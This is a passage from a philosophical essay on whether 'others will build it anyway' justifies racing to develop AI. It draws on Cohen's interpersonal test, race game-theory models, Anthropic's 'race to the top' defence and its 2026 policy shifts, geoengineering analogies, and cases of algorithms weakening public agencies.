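A police officer or a friend of the family could make this argument without shame, and it might well be good advice. If the kidnapper makes it, the premises are just as true and the conclusion follows just as well, but he disgraces himself because he is the one making the second premise true.

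Cohen turned this into what he called the interpersonal test, in which we imagine any member of society making an argument for a policy to any other. If some speaker couldn't meet a demand for justification, the argument doesn't justify the policy comprehensively. In Cohen's view, the argument for the tax cut fails when the rich make it to the poor, because a poor person can ask them why they would work less hard if the tax went back up to 60 percent, and they have no good answer.

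The test is about what the speakers owe the rest of us, so an argument can fail it and still be sound. The parents may still have to pay. Cohen notes that no policy for punishing crime has a comprehensive justification, since we need such policies only because some people behave in ways they can't justify, and he calls this consequence harmless.

A developer might argue that somebody will soon build dangerous AI whatever we do, and that we should build it because it would be better if careful people got there first. A journalist could make the first claim as a forecast, but a developer who makes it is helping to make it true and can be asked why.

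He has a better answer than the kidnapper, who could make his premise false by letting the child go. Suppose five companies are racing, and each says that the other four will carry on regardless. Each is right about the other four, and none could stop the race by leaving it, but each is also one of the four that its rivals point to. If all five chief executives jointly told the public that AI was coming whatever anyone did, they would sound much like the kidnapper, provided that nobody else was close to building it. Cohen's test covers both cases because it applies to anyone who makes a premise true or *helps* to make it true.

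In a 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, Sam Altman wrote that stopping the development of AI was almost certainly impossible, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements over safety and other matters, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Both groups of founders could truthfully say that others were already building AI, and each new company gave the next one more reason to say so.

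Claims about slow institutions can work in the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and AI to the hobbits trying to hurry him. Whether an institution is too slow depends on what it has to keep up with, and AI developers set much of that pace. If AI took twenty years to do what it is now doing in four, the same institutions would look much quicker. Amodei isn't using the comparison to excuse his company from public control. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the policy he sets out there would give governments authority to intervene when AI systems pose significant risks. A developer who argued that we must rely on AI because institutions are too slow would fail Cohen's test.

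### Whether the others would really race

How much a developer or government helps make the premise true depends on what its rivals would do if it held back. If they would race anyway, the premise is true whatever anyone says or does. If they would hold back too, saying that a race is inevitable may start one.

Game theorists distinguish these situations by their payoffs. Two countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back, and the table gives the payoffs to one of them, with higher numbers better. The first column of numbers comes from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to set out the view it opposes. The second comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).

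| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| You race and your rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| You hold back and your rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, 2 rather than 0 if it races). Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3. In the trust dilemma, a country does best by copying its rival (10 rather than 2 if the rival holds back, 1 rather than 0 if it races). Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

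Let p be the chance that your rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11 percent. A country that thinks its rival is 30 percent likely to hold back should hold back itself. If a run of speeches about an unstoppable race lowers that figure to 5 percent, it should race, and its rival, seeing this, should race as well, which would make the speeches' prediction true. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would have made no difference, because racing is better whatever the rival does.

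Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that even the country that wins the race could be badly harmed. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would let the first country to build it overpower all the others. If so, rivals who saw that they were losing would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A machine able to defeat any army would also be a disaster for its owners if they lost control of it. They would have little time to learn how to control it, because it would have to improve very fast to get so far ahead. Whoever commanded it would also have overwhelming power at home, and checks and balances might not survive.

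This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the assumption about overwhelming power. But leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, and a leader can believe in the prize without believing in the dangers. Donald Trump's response to the call for a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI wins", suggests that he does.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example meant to show how a rational state might build a dangerous AI. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The 20 percent quantifies the premise that others will build AI anyway, and it depends partly on what America does. If an agreement with inspections lowered the figure to 5 percent, America should hold back. If an American crash programme frightened China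 into starting its own, the figure might rise to 60 percent, and the American programme would seem more justified than when it began.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the winner's prize may be smaller than people think, because rivals can steal the technology or sabotage the project, and because a machine that escapes control gives its owner no advantage. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each country gets if both hold back, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only barely correct, because with those payoffs, and 1 each if both race, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. A real trust dilemma requires racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint, as it is for Katzke and Futerman.

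They warn that a country may cause its opponent to race by racing itself, which would make the case for racing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, because they think no one is ever in that position.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to make sense, which neither table shows. In the model, a country that races gains speed but runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses is slower but runs no such risk, an assumption that favors pausing. Let C be the harm from a catastrophe divided by the benefit of winning safely, so that C = 1 means a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good.

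Their formulas give the following results for two equally matched countries, if the winner takes everything and it is moderately uncertain who would win:

- If C is below about 0.8, both race.
- If C is above about 2.2, both pause, even if each expects the other to race.
- In between, each does best by doing what the other does.

The premise that others will race is self-fulfilling only in the middle range. The trust dilemma there can require much more trust than the one in the table. When C is 1, a country should pause only if it is about 70 percent sure that its rival will, compared with 11 percent before. People who say that cooperation needs only a little trust, or that it is hopeless, are relying on made-up payoffs.

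Suppose one country has a large lead and would win 80 percent of the time if both countries did the same thing. When C is 1, the model implies that the leader should pause even if the other country races, because it would probably still win and would win safely. The country that is behind should race, because rushing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A leader in this position can't justify racing on the grounds that its rival is racing, though it still has good reason to worry about the rival doing so.

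They argue that rising fear of losing control is moving the world towards restraint, and they cite expert statements, opinion polls and government action since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

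Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and note that America has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the subject and concludes that American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. But Rendall et al. think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

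If that is right, the American version of the premise was false at first but may become true. However, outsiders can't see everything China does, and the lack of public signs that it is racing is weaker evidence than inspections would provide. The four papers also aren't independent of one another, since Leonard Dung is an author of three. Still, nobody has shown that a race is inevitable, so the burden of proof is on those who cite its inevitability as a reason to race.

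Bank runs became rare in the United States after the government began insuring deposits in 1934. Customers no longer had to guess what other customers believed, because their money was safe either way. An agreement on AI with reliable inspection would similarly reduce the need to guess, by letting each country see what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about such an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary civilian AI. That difference seems less likely than it did in 2024, since the companies nearest to superintelligence sell versions of the same systems to the public.

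### The careful developer's defence

An individual company can accept all of this and still defend itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing it is reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. When many companies can build powerful systems, he says, how they do it "matters enormously".

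Bernard Williams described someone in a similar position in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. A person who looks only at consequences will tell George to take it. Williams thought this answer left out George's integrity by treating his deepest commitments as one more item to weigh. The developer's choice is harder to defend than George's in that a new AI company adds a post, while George fills an existing one. But the developer also expects AI to cure people, and George expects no such benefit from the weapons, which makes the developer's choice easier to defend in that respect.

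The defence has force as a claim about a single company at a given time. If the most careful of five companies closed tomorrow, its engineers would find work at the other four, and the race would continue with less caution. The developer could therefore answer Cohen's question by telling a member of the public that he builds AI because the world would be slightly more dangerous if he stopped.

The reply is that the company also affects how fast the others develop AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic induces others to copy the racing as well as the example. Suppose four companies are racing, the chance of disaster is 20 percent, and a careful fifth company joins. Its example makes the others more careful, which lowers the chance by 3 percentage points, but its competition leaves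 everyone less time for testing, which raises it by 4. The chance of disaster is now 21 percent, even though the newcomer is the best behaved of the five. Joining would have been right if the sizes of the two effects were swapped, and nobody has measured either effect.

A company could also stay in the industry without leading it. According to thezvi, Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second place. As an example of good influence, he says that Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often take an interest in those practices soon afterwards. A firm a few months behind the leaders could probably do this too. So even if the defence justifies taking part, it is a much weaker justification for being in front. To justify that, Anthropic would have to show that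 its influence depends on its lead.

### Promises in 2026

Events in 2026 tested both the defence and the reply. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

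This is what we would expect if the reply is right. The careful company was supposed to make its rivals more cautious, but here competition made it less cautious. A defender can answer that the old promise was a poor one because a pause by one company among equals would have achieved little. That may be true, but it means that each company's caution now depends on what the others do, and each can give the same reason for not pausing.

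Promising to pause if others pause is different from declining to pause unless they do. Katzke and Futerman explain that such a promise can resolve a trust dilemma, because it gives a rival who believes the promise a reason to hold back. Declining to pause unless others do gives a rival no such reason, since a company that meant to race regardless could say the same thing.

In September Amodei moved some way towards the first kind. He wrote that he had become convinced companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, with the same access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help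 from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and that the pace of AI had been a main topic of discussion there for weeks. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

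Altman's quick response is fair evidence for the race to the top, since one company accepted unwelcome scrutiny and its main rival promised to match it. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorses the plan. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. A company could do that without slowing its development of AI.

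These statements matter for Cohen's test even if nobody acts on them. Before September, a chief executive could say that his rivals were determined to press on. Now several of those rivals have said publicly that they would prefer a slower pace. If they mean it, the companies are in something like a trust dilemma, and none of them can treat the others' racing as fixed. Each company can now be asked whether it has offered to slow down if the others do, on verifiable terms.

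Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown. Trump rejected it, and China's *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In the model that Roussel and colleagues built, such restrictions make it safer for America to pause by widening its lead, but the wider lead also gives China more reason to rush. Each government can now cite the other's position as proof that restraint is pointless.

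By November, Amodei was setting out principles for legislation and listing what Anthropic had done voluntarily to meet them. He was appealing to an institution, though people in his industry often hear that institutions are too slow to help. His appeal doesn't show that the legislation will pass, but a company that wants a law to restrain itself and its competitors can hardly also argue that we need AI because law doesn't work.

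### Whether hope in AI weakens reform

A race makes AI more likely. The Failure premise could come true less visibly, if people who expect AI to solve their problems stop trying to reform their institutions.

Philosophers have already debated this argument about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some scientists proposed researching it on the grounds that governments were failing to cut emissions. In *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out their reasoning roughly as follows. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but countries have made little progress and probably won't make much soon. Our descendants may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering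 is less bad, and it won't be available unless we start research now.

Gardiner objected to what the argument leaves out, though he didn't claim it was obviously wrong. The people who make it belong to the generation whose failure it assumes, so they are treating their own future conduct as something they can predict but not control, as Professor Procrastinate does with his book review. The argument is also suspiciously convenient for them, because it lets them go on emitting and pay only for some research while later generations bear the risk. Gardiner called this sort of convenient reasoning moral corruption. He also thought that if we really expected to leave our descendants in such a terrible position, we would owe them much more than a research programme.

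Eric Schmidt's remark about the climate goals closely parallels the argument for geoengineering. "We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" serves as the premise about slow progress, and AI replaces the reflective particles as the remedy. But Schmidt's case is stronger in one respect, because the particles would only mask the warming, whereas better batteries and cheaper clean power would reduce emissions and make a carbon tax easier for voters to accept.

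Gardiner's worry is partly a prediction about behaviour, and Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested it in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016). They gave more than 650 ordinary people in Germany the chance to spend money on cutting emissions. Those who had learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere spent more than those who hadn't, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

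Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 Americans for *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*. Some of them read about ways of taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Reading about certain methods, including machines that capture the gas directly from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. In some cases, a direct effect in the other direction partly cancelled this indirect effect.

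These results are consistent with each other if frightening technologies motivate people to act and comforting ones reduce their sense of urgency. AI can be frightening or comforting, but someone who has just heard that it will solve climate change probably reacts more like the Americans who read about carbon removal than the Germans who read about putting sulphur in the atmosphere. This is a guess, because neither experiment mentioned AI.

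In an experimental game that Andrews, Delton and Kline reported in 2022, one player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering and the rest decided how much to contribute to preventing a disaster. The others kept contributing even when that player used it. The players in charge had expected them to contribute less, and many refused to use the technology for that reason, which left everyone worse off. So a mistaken fear that hope for a technical remedy will weaken reform can also do harm.

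None of this settles what ministers do, and nobody can randomly assign ministers to hear about AI. A finance minister who postpones a carbon tax because they expect technology to make it unnecessary soon changes far more than a voter who feels a little less threatened.

Hope may be worth having even if it weakens reform. Suppose reform has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem. A large AI programme lowers this to 30 percent by drawing away attention and money, but has an independent 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65 percent. People have made the Failure premise truer by acting on it, but they were still right to act. If AI's chance of success were only 10 percent, however, the combined chance would be 37 percent, which is lower than for reform alone, and the programme would have done harm. The break-even point is about 14 percent,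 so a self-fulfilling premise is most dangerous when the remedy is unlikely to work.

### When AI weakens the institutions themselves

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI weakens courts, universities and the press simply by operating inside them, whatever anyone hopes it will do. They call current AI systems a death sentence for civic institutions. As they see it, people who rely on AI lose their expertise, decisions get made without the human argument that would have exposed mistakes, and colleagues deal with machines instead of one another.

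Junior lawyers who have software draft every contract may never learn to recognise a bad one, and fifteen years later their firm would have no senior lawyers who could check the software. If this happened widely, each AI system that a government bought because its agencies were failing would make them fail more, which would strengthen the case for buying another.

But the claim is much too sweeping. Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from how AI systems work and what institutions need, which can show that a danger exists but not how large it is. Americans' trust in Congress and newspapers had been falling for decades before chatbots were widely used. Some evidence also points the other way. In the British experiments described earlier, groups that used an AI mediator came closer to agreement. New Jersey gave its judges a risk score as part of a reform that greatly reduced the number of people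 in jail awaiting trial. A risk score that informs a judge under new rules is very different from a program that replaces her. A defender of the remedy argument could even quote the paper's title in support, reasoning that if our institutions are dying, we need something to replace them.

The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* reports of 2018 and 2019 collect cases that support a narrower version of the claim. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. In 2016 the state began to rely on an algorithm, and some people lost much of their care. One woman with cerebral palsy had her hours cut from 56 a week to 32. Nobody could explain the cuts to the people affected. Legal aid lawyers who sued the state found that the program had left out conditions it should have counted.

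Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse around 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases decided without human involvement and found 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. By then, many of the accused had lost wages or tax refunds to penalties.

Neither program was AI in today's sense, and a modern system might have made fewer mistakes. The cases still show how a fix can weaken an agency's ability to work without it. When nurses stop using their judgment and officials stop reading files, the agency loses the people who could have noticed that something was wrong. It then really can't manage without software, but the officials who caused that dependence have the least standing to cite it as an argument. In both states, though, courts and lawyers eventually stopped the programs, so other institutions could still correct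 these failures.

### Hiding a problem and hindering its solution

Van Kempen and colleagues suggest asking whether a technological fix hides the social problem and whether it hinders social solutions. These questions are more useful than asking whether something is a fix, and their answers can differ. A painkiller that hides a knee injury hinders recovery if the patient goes running, but helps if it lets her do her exercises.

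Software that helps a power grid carry more wind energy neither hides the underlying problem nor obstructs the institutional remedy. Everyone can still see the emissions figures, and a carbon tax would work at least as well as before. Michigan's system did obstruct the remedy, because it made it harder to reach an official who would look at the file. It also hid the problem by turning the agency's failure to examine claims properly into a list of supposed cheats. Driverless cars could either hinder or help better road design. If they handled a badly designed junction well enough, they would hide its danger, and a city might then leave it as it was for cyclists. But the cars also record every near miss, and if companies had to share those records, the city would know which junction to rebuild first.

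A fix that hides a problem may still be the best available option. Doctors would not withhold insulin from a diabetic because it hid the high price of healthy food. The questions are more useful for deciding what a government should keep doing alongside the fix than for deciding whether to use one.

For advanced AI as a remedy for climate change, the answer to the first question is fairly reassuring, because people will see temperatures continue to rise whatever anyone promises. The answer to the second depends on how a government funds the research. A government that pays for AI research by cutting its climate ministry, and delays its carbon tax until the research succeeds, is helping to make the Failure premise true. If it pays for the same research with a carbon tax, it will have the tax whether or not the AI ever works.
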